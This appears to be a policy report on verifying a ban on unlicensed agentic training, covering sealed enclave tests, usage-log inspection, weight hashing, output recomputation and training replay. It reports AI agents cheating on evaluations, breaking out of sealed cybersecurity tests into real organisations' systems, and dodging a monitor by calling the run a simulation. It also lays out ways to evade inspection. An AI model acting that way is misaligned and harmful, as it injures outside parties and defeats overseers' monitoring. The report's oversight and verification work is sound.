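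Even a bare score can help a developer improve a model. Evolution strategies need only one number per copy of the model, so they can use a success rate on 500 tasks, even though it has only 501 possible values and gives the model nothing to imitate. An evaluator that scored every version a developer sent would be supplying the reward for agentic training, though it would probably notice 15,000 submissions. Developers can also use scores to choose among a few versions, which is harder to spot and already happens. Trask and colleagues cite research finding that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the best.

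The regime should encourage testing a tool model at every checkpoint, and a cap on submissions would conflict with that. The evaluator could instead send full scores to the regulator and tell the developer only whether each checkpoint was within the legal limit.

### What a developer loses without transcripts

A failed run scores 0 whether the cause is a weak model, a badly built harness or a broken grader. A developer that saw only scores would not know whether to fix its model or dispute the test.

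A good score can also be misleading. In OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, agents searched online for answers they were meant to work out themselves, and a success by that route would have counted as skill. OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages to one another. OpenAI concluded that difficult or impossible tasks had been a significant factor in driving agents to probe their surroundings, which it could not have learned from a success rate.

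Other evaluators have found transcripts just as useful. An automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR detect many cases of cheating and judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. CAISI reports that its work with the UK's AI Security Institute led OpenAI and Anthropic to make specific security improvements. Developers need more than a score to make such improvements.

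One compromise is a reading room, where the developer's engineers can read transcripts on the evaluator's screens but cannot copy them. This fits an exemption for lessons that humans learn, but it is slow. A 20,000-token transcript is about 15,000 words, or an hour's reading, so one person would need two years of full-time work to read 4,000 of them. A language model inside the evaluator's systems could pick out the runs worth reading. The evaluator would have to keep that model's summaries short and have a person check them, or the developer could use the summaries as training examples. Releasing only the failed runs would not be safe, because developers can train on those too.

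### A sealed facility

The two sides can also bring the weights and tasks together on a machine that neither can inspect. Such machines use an *enclave*, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts with a key that even the machine's owner can't read. The chip also signs a hash of the software it has loaded, using a secret that its manufacturer built in. This signed statement, called an *attestation*, lets someone check remotely what the machine is running.

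In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, the two sides first start an enclave with software they have both agreed to. Each side checks that the attestation matches the hash it expects before sending in its encrypted weights or tasks and the code to run them. Either side may redact secret parts of its code if those parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they have chosen.

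In 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenMined (the nonprofit that makes the PySyft software) and several partners ran a double-blind evaluation of the model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One set of prompts came from an unused reserve of the AILuminate safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI safety institute supplied another. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights. Staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) decrypted and judged the answers to the AILuminate prompts, so transcripts existed but Google had no access to them. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, in 2024, used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

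*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents its method as an advance on contracts and promises not to log prompts, but the method still requires trust. Google could not easily rebuild its model software from open parts, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, and Google owned both the model and the cloud. Enclave security assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude, and a regulator would have more reason to believe this if the provider were not also the developer under test.

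Chip flaws could also make enclaves insecure. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, list several known attacks on enclaves, and Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers it unclear whether enclaves' security assumptions are acceptable for governing AI. A large developer might spend heavily to defeat an enclave whose attestation protected the developer from a ban.

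Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed model with 8 billion parameters in an enclave without a graphics processor. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, so it would have needed three hours to write 20,000 tokens. The uncompressed model took under two minutes on an ordinary graphics processor. A year later, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight protected graphics processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclaves, report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026) that protection slowed ordinary use by about 7%. The slowdown was 33% when tools recorded the model's internal activity, mostly because the tools forced the software into a mode that sends many more messages across the encrypted link between processors.

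These trials did not involve long agentic tasks. Google's pilot used one graphics processor and sets of prompts. For an agentic test, the harness, the sandboxes and the grader would have to run inside the enclave, and a task that needed the open internet would break its isolation. Trask and colleagues speculate that the enclave could halt if a model altered its own harness or sandbox. The attestation they describe measures software as it loads, so detecting such a change would require further checks during the run.

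An attested result can also help an inspector by including the hash of the weights. If customers or inspectors can check the hash of the model on sale, a developer can't submit a tame model for testing and sell a different one. Schnabl and colleagues' design publishes the attested result in a log and lets users confirm that the model answering them is the one that produced the result.

Sealing a test facility cannot show that the developer is not training agents in another building. If a regime required all agentic tests to take place in sealed facilities or at outside evaluators, a large task library and many sandboxes at the developer would be stronger evidence of training, because testing would no longer be a lawful explanation for them. The drafter would still have to define an environment, but agentic testing could continue.

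### Who pays the evaluator and who writes the tasks

Moving tests outside makes the regime depend on a few organisations. METR, among the best known of them, reported two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key to public models and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so many tokens. In the second, a fault in a public website made unpublished evaluation data accessible in principle, including some sensitive transcripts that should not have been in that database. METR (2026) believes the attackers did not reach them. It has since hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer. An organisation that held agentic transcripts from every developer would attract more determined attackers.

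Sealed tests would leave evaluators with less to guard but would add other work. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review held them back more than computing did. Earlier projects also built a new protocol for each kind of audit. *Cove*, a system for audits among several parties that distrust one another, is designed to cut some of this work. CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 and expects the results to inform voluntary standards (CAISI, 2026).

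Evaluators also depend on the companies they test. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies have given it access and tokens. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information under a non-disclosure agreement. Government evaluators have also relied on agreements with companies, such as those CAISI announced with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A tool-only regime should give evaluators a legal right of access and let the regulator assign them. Developers could ask an evaluator to remove trade secrets from a report but not to change its findings.

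The evaluator's suppliers may also have divided interests. A company that sells environments can sell one set of tasks to an evaluator for testing and a similar set to a developer for training, without leaking the evaluator's tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argues that HCAST's published task descriptions are enough for a developer to hire vendors such as Scale, Mercor and Surge to produce more tasks of the same kind. Evaluators can write their own tasks, as CAISI did with PortBench, and keep the descriptions private, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge the test's quality.

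A regulator could also help inspectors by requiring vendors to register each sale of agentic tasks, with the buyer and the quantity. A developer that declared a test of 500 tasks but bought 14,000 would have to explain the other 13,500. The register would miss free public collections and tasks that developers make themselves, but it would cover custom work, which vendors have their own reasons to record.

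## What usage logs can show

The software that carries out an agentic run can also record it in a usage log. An inspector can search millions of log entries by computer, whereas a single transcript may take an hour to read. How much the inspector can learn from the search depends on what the entries contain and whether the developer could have left some out.

### What each entry should contain

Training software already handles most of the information an inspector would want. *Polar* (2026) describes a system for training agents in any harness. Its sample request includes the task, the group of attempts it belongs to, the number of attempts, the time limit, the harness and the grader. A log meant for inspection needs at least eight fields.

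| Field | Suggests a test | Suggests training |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A fixed set, declared beforehand | Batches drawn from a large pool, or a few tasks repeated as the weights change |
| Attempt number | The same total for every task | A total that depends on earlier scores |
| Checkpoint identifier | One checkpoint throughout | A new checkpoint after each batch |
| Sampling settings | No randomness | Enough randomness to make attempts differ |
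| Token probabilities | Not stored | Stored for every token the model wrote |
| Score | Goes into a success rate | Goes into a comparison with other attempts at the task |
| Requesting account | Testing staff or an outside evaluator | A training job |
| Destination of the transcript | An archive closed to trainers | A trainer, or storage that a trainer reads |

Most of these signs are weak on their own. Five attempts per task looks like a test, for example, but *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes training with 16 attempts at tasks the model had always failed, 8 at tasks with mixed results and 5 at tasks it had always solved. Group-relative scoring learns nothing from a task when all the attempts get the same score. If the model solves the task with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance of this is

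p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model solves a task 10% of the time, the chance that every attempt fails is 59% with five attempts and 19% with sixteen. A trainer therefore has good reason to run extra attempts on hard tasks, to get at least one success for the model to learn from. A tester normally runs the same number on every task to keep the success rates comparable. Attempt counts that vary with earlier scores are therefore better evidence of training than any particular number of attempts.

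The software should record the checkpoint with every request to the model, not once per run. In *Orchard* (2026), another training system, a service always runs the latest weights, so a log that recorded only the service's name would not show that the model had changed. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a system that can replace the weights between actions in the same run. A log showing such a replacement would be strong evidence of training, because the resulting score would not measure any single model and would be of little use to a tester. Confirming that the recorded checkpoint was the one used requires records of the weights themselves.

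Sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses its words. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes tests with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token. Repeated attempts are then nearly identical, so greedy decoding is unsuitable for GRPO. Evolution strategies could still use it, because each copy of the model already differs from the others. Random sampling is little evidence of either testing or training, because a tester who makes several attempts also wants them to vary.

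Stored token probabilities suggest training. *Rufus-Air* also sends the trainer a loss mask, which marks the tokens to train on. A tester has no use for a loss mask, so finding one in the log also suggests training. But a trainer can work out the mask later from the transcript, so a log without one could still come from training.

A log should record the conditions under which the grader produced each score. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon service that supplies sandboxes for training agents. The paper reports that 15 of 500 known repairs from SWE-bench Verified passed under some conditions and failed under others, often because the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. If the log omits those conditions, an inspector who reruns the grader and gets a different score cannot tell whether someone altered the original score or the conditions changed.

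Knowing which account made a request helps distinguish testing from training only if testers and trainers use separate accounts. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes evaluating a model while it trains, using the same functions that produce its training runs, so a single job could request both kinds of run from one account.

### Counting the runs

One hypothetical developer tests a single checkpoint on 500 tasks with 5 attempts at each, which makes 2,500 runs. Another trains a model through 400 updates, each using 64 tasks with 16 attempts per task. The training produces 409,600 runs over up to 400 checkpoints, about 164 times as many runs as the test, so an inspector could tell the two developers apart from the run count alone.

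This example uses the batch size described as typical in NVIDIA's contributor guide. NVIDIA used the same size for the agentic stage of one model (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026) and the software-engineering stage of another (*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*, 2026). But other published recipes use much smaller batches.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to work in a terminal. Each of the 500 updates used 8 tasks with 32 attempts per task, for a total of at least 128,000 attempts. The true total was higher because their software discarded any group of attempts with identical scores and ran others to fill the batch. On one collection of easy tasks, training took up to seven times the minimum number of attempts.

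*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used 8 attempts at each of 16 tasks per update, for 80 updates. That makes 10,240 runs in total, only four times as many as in the hypothetical test.

Sandbox counts did not distinguish Amazon's smallest training jobs from testing. In two of its four training campaigns in October 2026, 48 jobs used 119,997 agent sandboxes, an average of about 2,500 each. Each job made 50 updates, which would need only 1,600 runs at the usual four tasks per update and eight attempts at each task, so even an inspector who knew the recipe would have expected too few sandboxes.

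| Activity | Tasks × attempts at a time | Updates | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical test | 500 × 5 | None | 2,500 |
| Smallest Amazon jobs, from Yan and colleagues | Usually 4 × 8 | 50 | About 2,500 |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 16 × 8 | 80 | 10,240 |
| Ivison and colleagues | 8 × 32 | 500 | At least 128,000 |
| Hypothetical training | 64 × 16 | 400 | 409,600 |

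An inspector who went by the name of the task set would also have mistaken the Amazon jobs for testing, since their tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark. The inspector could have recognized them as training from the pattern of about 100 attempts at each of 24 tasks, spread over changing weights. Yan and colleagues studied the sandboxes, not what the models learned, so these jobs may have improved the models only slightly. A regulator might be willing to overlook training on that scale, but it could not overlook the 128,000 runs that took the 9-billion-parameter model of Ivison and colleagues from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

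### Lawful work with the same pattern

Some tests need far more attempts than the training they accompany. *RLVE* (2025), a study of training on reasoning problems, used 16 attempts per problem in training and 64 on competition mathematics tests. Those were not agentic tasks, but a tester might want the same precision for agents. At 64 attempts per task, a 500-task test would take 32,000 runs, about three times as many as the 10,240-run training job.

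Red teams also produce long logs, since an automated attacker may try thousands of variations against one target. The log should identify the checkpoints of the attacker and the target. If neither checkpoint changes, the red team is only revising its prompts. If the attacker's weights change, the team is training an attacker, which requires a licence. If the target's weights change as well, the developer is training both models, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red and its defenders.

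A developer may also train a tool by reinforcement learning on single-step work. In one stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a model proposed code repairs without running any commands. Each update used 2,048 answers, and training typically converged within 40 to 50 updates, or roughly 80,000 to 100,000 answers. The log of such a job would show repeated attempts, changing checkpoints and output sent to a trainer, but the job would still be lawful under the update rule. An inspector would also need the number of tool calls in each run to recognise it.

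Testing every checkpoint of a permitted training job is the hardest kind of testing to distinguish from reinforcement learning, because it can take as many runs or more. The study of small search agents saved a checkpoint every 10 updates and tested each on 51,713 questions, so the longest job produced 31 checkpoints and 1.6 million test answers. At five attempts per question, the training would have produced as many answers only if every update had used more than 1,000 questions.

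A developer could test each of 400 checkpoints on 64 tasks, with 16 attempts per task, and produce a log that matches the hypothetical training run in tasks, attempts, checkpoints and volume. Timing might help distinguish testing from training. Reinforcement learning on those tasks can continue for at most a few updates without their scores, while a model that is only being tested on them can keep training. If a grader fails for a day and new checkpoints keep arriving, the checkpoints probably don't depend on its scores.

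### Where the transcript goes

The destination field directly distinguishes these two developers, because only one developer's transcripts and scores are read by a trainer. For an inspector, 2,500 transcripts that a training job has read are better evidence of a violation than a million in a closed archive.

The field also captures training that happens long after the run. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA built an environment in which agents answer questions from company filings, and it used the same tools there for data generation, training and evaluation. Stronger models first solved the questions, and the developers then sorted the questions into a pool for imitation or a pool for reinforcement learning, according to how hard they had been to solve. At the time of each run, a log would have shown a frozen model earning a score, as in a test, and only the later move into a training pool distinguished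 the run from one.

A log entry written at the end of a run cannot show whether the transcript was later moved into training data, so the log must also record each later time a person or program reads, copies or exports the transcript. A hash of each transcript would let an inspector check a training set for exact copies, but changing a single word would prevent a match.

Developers can also be wrong about where their data goes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations caused a fraction of the company's training jobs to train on its models' written reasoning, which it works hard to keep out of training. An honest developer might make the same mistake with test transcripts, and its signed declaration that no trainer reads them would then be false. Records of actual reads are more reliable than a label the developer fills in.

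Even a complete record of transcript reads doesn't show what the reader did with the transcripts. If a coding model opened 10,000 transcripts, the inspector also has to trace that model's output.

### What Anthropic found in its own logs

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own logs in 2026 for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a cybersecurity test that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

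Those 141,006 runs, all from cybersecurity tests, are as many as the hypothetical training would use in about 138 updates, or a third of its total. A regulator that treated such a volume as proof of training would have wrongly accused a company of breaking the law when it was only testing its models.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The transcripts had been available all along, but Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. It began the full review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic had reached two affected organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed anything.

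The review also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, in a set that the first search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on a search by AI agents. The search left out these transcripts, so reading the others more carefully would not have helped. To avoid this mistake, an inspector needs a list of every system that can start a run, including those of outside partners. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that one company, Irregular, built the tests in all four incidents.

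Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from reinforcement learning environments as well as tests. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says almost no other developer could do this, and a regulator might struggle to do it too.

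The search found all four known incidents, but this is only modest evidence that it would have caught a fifth incident. A method that catches 47% of such incidents would catch all four about 5% of the time.

The search was also easier than an inspector's would be, because internet access leaves addresses in a transcript. Later training on a transcript leaves no mark in it, so an inspector would have to search the records of who read the file.

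Text in a transcript can mislead an automated reader as well. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. An inspector's software should give little weight to statements in a transcript about the transcript's purpose.

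### Why most alarms would be false

An automated detector for illegal training could also flag more lawful campaigns than illegal ones, because most agentic work is likely to be lawful. Suppose developers carry out 1,000 campaigns in a year, each a set of runs with one declared purpose, and 10 of them are illegal training. A detector that flags 95% of the illegal campaigns and 5% of the lawful ones would flag 9 or 10 illegal campaigns and about 50 lawful ones. These figures are hypothetical, and a detector based on run counts would probably do worse.

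The detector flags 9.5 of the 10 illegal campaigns on average, and 49.5 of the 990 lawful ones. That makes about 59 flags, of which about 16% are right. The same result follows from the odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate) = (10 ÷ 990) × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.19

A flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 19, but those odds start at 1 to 99. If only one campaign in 1,000 were illegal, fewer than 2% of flags would be right.

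Fifty-nine flags a year are few enough to investigate, so the detector would still help investigators decide where to look. It would be a poor basis for penalties, since about 50 of those flagged would be lawful testers. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of correct flags to 49%. Requiring a second, equally accurate check to agree would raise it to 78% but miss about one violation in ten, provided the two checks made their errors independently. Two searches of the same log would not be independent, because a missing entry would affect both. Storage records and a vendor's invoices would be closer to independent.

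Reviewers who see five false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss the real ones. Anthropic had a related problem with monitors that look for flaws in its training environments. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A regulator could require a written reason for each dismissal, and could have a trusted tester plant a few mock violations in the logs each year to measure how many its inspectors catch.

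### Logs that the developer writes about itself

All of this depends on the log being accurate and complete, but the developer under inspection writes it. A developer that wants to hide training could alter old entries, falsely label new ones, or run agents without logging them.

Altering old entries is the easiest of these to prevent. In an append-only log, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. The developer signs the newest hash every day and sends it to the regulator. If the developer later rewrites last month's entries, the new hashes will not match the signed ones. The hashes do not reveal the log's contents to the regulator.

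A signature on a log entry doesn't guarantee that the entry is true or reveal runs that were never logged. Having the software that serves the model write the log and number the entries helps, because every request has to pass through that software and a deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbering. But a developer could start a second copy of the software with logging switched off. To detect this, inspectors need to compare the log with other records, preferably ones that the developer keeps for its own reasons or that someone else holds.

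Sandbox counts are one such record, though Amazon's figures show that they rarely match the number of runs exactly. In one of the company's campaigns, agents tried to start 453,155 times and the service recorded 396,810 sandboxes, 12% fewer. In another, the shortfall was 30%. Many starts had failed, and some software had counted each retry as a new start, but Yan and colleagues could not classify all of the remaining difference. There can also be more sandboxes than runs. In an earlier trial, the service created 891 sandboxes for grading, never used 450 of them, and used others more than once.

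If inspectors had to accept a 12% mismatch, a developer with 3.3 million logged runs could hide all 409,600 runs of the hypothetical training. Inspectors could narrow this margin by requiring the model server, the sandbox service and the grader to record the same permanent identifier for each run. Amazon's sandboxes kept no logs of the requests they received, so inspectors could not have learned from them afterwards who had used them or for what.

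Invoices are harder to falsify because an outside company issues them. Ivison and colleagues estimate that the sandboxes for one of their training jobs would have cost about $3,150 from a commercial vendor, or at most 2.5 cents for each of at least 128,000 runs. At that price, the hypothetical test would cost about $60 and the hypothetical training about $10,000. The difference would be obvious on a small company's invoice, but a large developer could easily spend $10,000 on sandboxes for lawful tests. Developers that run their own sandboxes receive no invoice. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost Amazon between 1.7% and 4.0% as much as the graphics processors did, so sandbox spending would be hard to notice in a total computing budget.

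### Trade secrets and private data

A developer may have good reason to withhold parts of a transcript, such as prompts, internal code and details of other organisations' security. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it planned to release only one transcript, lightly redacted, to protect the organisations involved.

An inspector can check most of the log, including attempt counts, checkpoints and destinations, without reading what the model wrote. If each task had a coded name, the inspector could see when a task recurs without learning what it is. The developer should have to use the same codes in its testing and training records so that the inspector can match them.

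Someone still has to read a small random sample of transcripts to check that entries labelled as ordinary chat are not agentic runs. If the 409,600 runs of the hypothetical training were mislabelled among 481 million transcripts, the total that Anthropic searched, they would make up about 0.085% of the total. A sample of 3,500 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The inspector must draw the sample, and only after the developer has signed the log, because a developer that knew in advance which transcripts would be read could correct just those labels.

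The terms of access matter as much as the size of the sample. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, although it made no redactions. For the investigation of the four incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information. The law would have to guarantee inspectors this wider access, because a developer with something to hide would offer only the narrower kind.

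## What weight and gradient records can show

The developer writes the usage log, which lists the checkpoint used in each run. An inspector can check that entry by examining the weights and the files that training jobs leave behind. With good records, the inspector can confirm that a particular model came from a particular training job, but not that the developer ran no other jobs.

### Fingerprints of the weights

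The simplest check is to hash the model's weights before and after a test. If the hashes match, the weights in the hashed file did not change. Hashing a large model one number at a time is slow. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead split each array of numbers into chunks, hash the chunks in parallel on the graphics processor, and then hash the list of results. The inspector needs to keep only a short string, not a copy of the weights.

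A hash mismatch needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove that training took place. The hash doesn't show whether one weight changed or all of them. Storing the weights in a less precise number format also changes the hash, so a developer would have to register every converted version of a model along with the original.

A match shows only that one copy of one weights file is unchanged. The developer may be training another copy elsewhere, or may train on the test's transcripts a month later. The check also misses prompts and notes that improve the agent, because they are stored outside the weights. Training with evolution strategies could pass the check for a while, because the software can add noise to the weights in memory and remove it after scoring, so the file doesn't change until the software applies an update.

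Adapters also leave the file untouched. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a model, freezes each original matrix of weights W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product modifies it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Here α is a scaling constant and r, the rank, is a small number such as 8. If W₀ has d columns and d′ rows, it contains d × d′ numbers, while the adapter contains only r × (d + d′).

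An adapter can be thousands of times smaller than its base model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, lists the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. The model has 126 layers, each with a "query" matrix of 16,384 by 16,384, or 268 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for that matrix has 262,144 numbers, about a thousandth as many. Adapting the query matrix and the smaller "value" matrix in every layer takes about 51 million numbers, or 0.1 gigabytes. The base model takes 810 gigabytes, roughly 8,000 times as much. Even rank-64 adapters on all the large matrices in every layer would take only about 5 gigabytes.

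A developer could keep an agentic adapter on a memory stick and attach it to a tool model without changing the model's hash. The hash therefore has to cover adapters too, and the inspector has to confirm that the server used only the hashed files.

### Recomputing a model's output

An inspector can test which weights a server used by recomputing some of its output. The inspector picks a run from the log, feeds the stored transcript through the declared checkpoint, and compares the results with what the server recorded. This doesn't require a sandbox, because the transcript already contains the output of every command. It also takes less time than the original run, because a model can process existing text several times faster than it can write it.

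The results rarely match exactly, because computers round after every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips add them in different orders. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained the same way on different chips can be equally accurate yet make very different predictions.

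*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that tolerates these differences. Once every 32 tokens, the server records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones. It compresses each set into 258 bytes, so a 20,000-token transcript needs about 160 kilobytes. The checker later runs the declared model over the text and counts how many of the 128 numbers in each set disagree.

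In honest runs on different chips and software, at most 28 of the 128 numbers differed in their rough size. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, at least 67 did. They set the limit at 38 and had no false alarms or misses in their tests, which also covered substituted models and number formats. The hardware tests used 400 prompts per model, so the true error rate could still be as high as 0.7%, which would matter to an inspector who checks thousands of runs.

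*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the tokens themselves. A model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers the software generates from a seed. If the server discloses the seed, a checker can repeat the choice at every position. When the server ran the model as declared, more than 98% of the tokens matched. The method could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a version compressed to four bits per weight within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect.

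Mixed hardware made some changes much harder to detect. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version of the method could reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the server and the checker used the same hardware set-up, but not when the honest runs came from several. Karvonen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a larger Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs.

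Disclosing the seed also fixes a weakness in TOPLOC. Its fingerprints of internal activity show that a text is consistent with that activity, but not that the model wrote it, because a dishonest provider could take text from anywhere, run the declared model over it and record perfect fingerprints. With a shared seed, the text also has to match the tokens the model would sample with that seed.

Other researchers have reduced the computation these checks need or made them more exact. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a way to check selected layers without rerunning the whole model, with overheads below 1%. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. A checker without the same graphics processor could then require an exact match for that part of the calculation.

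For a tool-only regime, the hard case is a model that has had only a little agentic training. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect than the large changes they tested. Longer samples make it easier to detect. Suppose recomputing the server's output with the same weights gives a mismatch on 2% of tokens, and recomputing it with slightly different weights gives a mismatch on 3%. If the mismatches are independent, about 2,600 tokens would distinguish the two cases with a 5% chance of error either way. If the rates were 2% and 2.1%, it would take about 220,000 tokens, or eleven transcripts of 20,000 tokens.

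With a sensitive enough check, an inspector could sample runs from a log to confirm that the declared checkpoint produced them. If 60 randomly chosen runs all match, the inspector can be 95% confident that the checkpoint produced at least 95% of the runs in the log. A reinforcement learning job logged under a single checkpoint would fail this test because its weights change during training.

### Replaying a training job

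An inspector can also repeat part of a training job and check whether it produces the same weights. Besides a copy of the weights, this requires other records, which in *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) include the state of the optimiser (the software that turns gradients into weight changes), the state of the random number generator, the current position in the data, and the step-size schedule. AdamW, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, storing these at four bytes each would add 3.2 terabytes to every 810-gigabyte checkpoint.

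The developer doesn't need to store the gradients, because a checker can recompute them from the weights and the batch of data. Recording how far each step moved the weights takes little storage, though, and the checker can use unusual values to decide which steps to examine.

Replay can show which kind of training took place. GRPO scales each token's contribution to the update by the advantage of its run, and plain imitation doesn't, so if a developer declares imitation but used GRPO, an exact replay of the declared recipe will end at different weights from the developer's.

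*Proof-of-learning.* *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed hashing the training data and re-running selected stretches between checkpoints. In 2021, Jia and colleagues developed a similar method, which they called proof-of-learning, to let a developer show that it had trained a model and not stolen it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains how a checker could use it to look for undeclared data:

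1. The developer hands over a series of checkpoints, with the data used between them and the optimiser's state.
2. The checker tests whether the first checkpoint looks random, as it should if no training came before it.
3. The checker picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, usually those with the largest changes between them.
4. The checker retrains from the earlier checkpoint in each pair, using the recorded data.
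5. If the result is too far from the later checkpoint, the checker rejects the record.

Other researchers soon found ways to forge proof-of-learning records. The checker has to allow for rounding differences, and a forger can exploit that allowance. A forger can also choose starting weights or invent data so that a false history ends at the right weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) warns that a developer may be able to construct a second history that leads to exactly the same weights. Proof-of-learning only had to withstand forgers with less computing power than the original training took, but a developer hiding illegal training would have at least that much.

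*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes proof-of-training-data, a method meant to catch a developer who reports false training data. The developer hashes every item in the training set and combines the hashes into a seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one item would change the whole order, so it is hard to tailor false data to a known result. The developer then trains the model and gives the checker the data, code and checkpoints.

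The checker looks for signs of memorisation, because a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on. For an item d, the checker computes

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. This figure should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d and then fade. Testing 1% of the data this way costs about 1.3% as much as the original training. The checker then retrains any stretches that look suspicious.

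In experiments with GPT-2, the memorisation test detected invented checkpoints and skipped data, but not secretly added data, because the checker had no copy of it to test. Retraining did detect added data, even when it made up only 5% of one stretch of training. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who added a modest amount of data to a few stretches would escape detection.

Agentic data can be a very small addition to a model's training data. Golubev and colleagues improved a model with 6,548 successful transcripts, or about 131 million tokens at 20,000 tokens each. By the European Commission's formula, Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many.

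The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces the data during training and the developer cannot fix its order beforehand. A tool-only regime could use this limitation by requiring that unlicensed training use only a dataset hashed before the job begins. Agentic reinforcement learning could not comply, but neither could lawful reinforcement learning on single-step tasks, which would need its own rule. A developer could still get around the requirement by collecting transcripts, hashing them and then training a model to imitate them.

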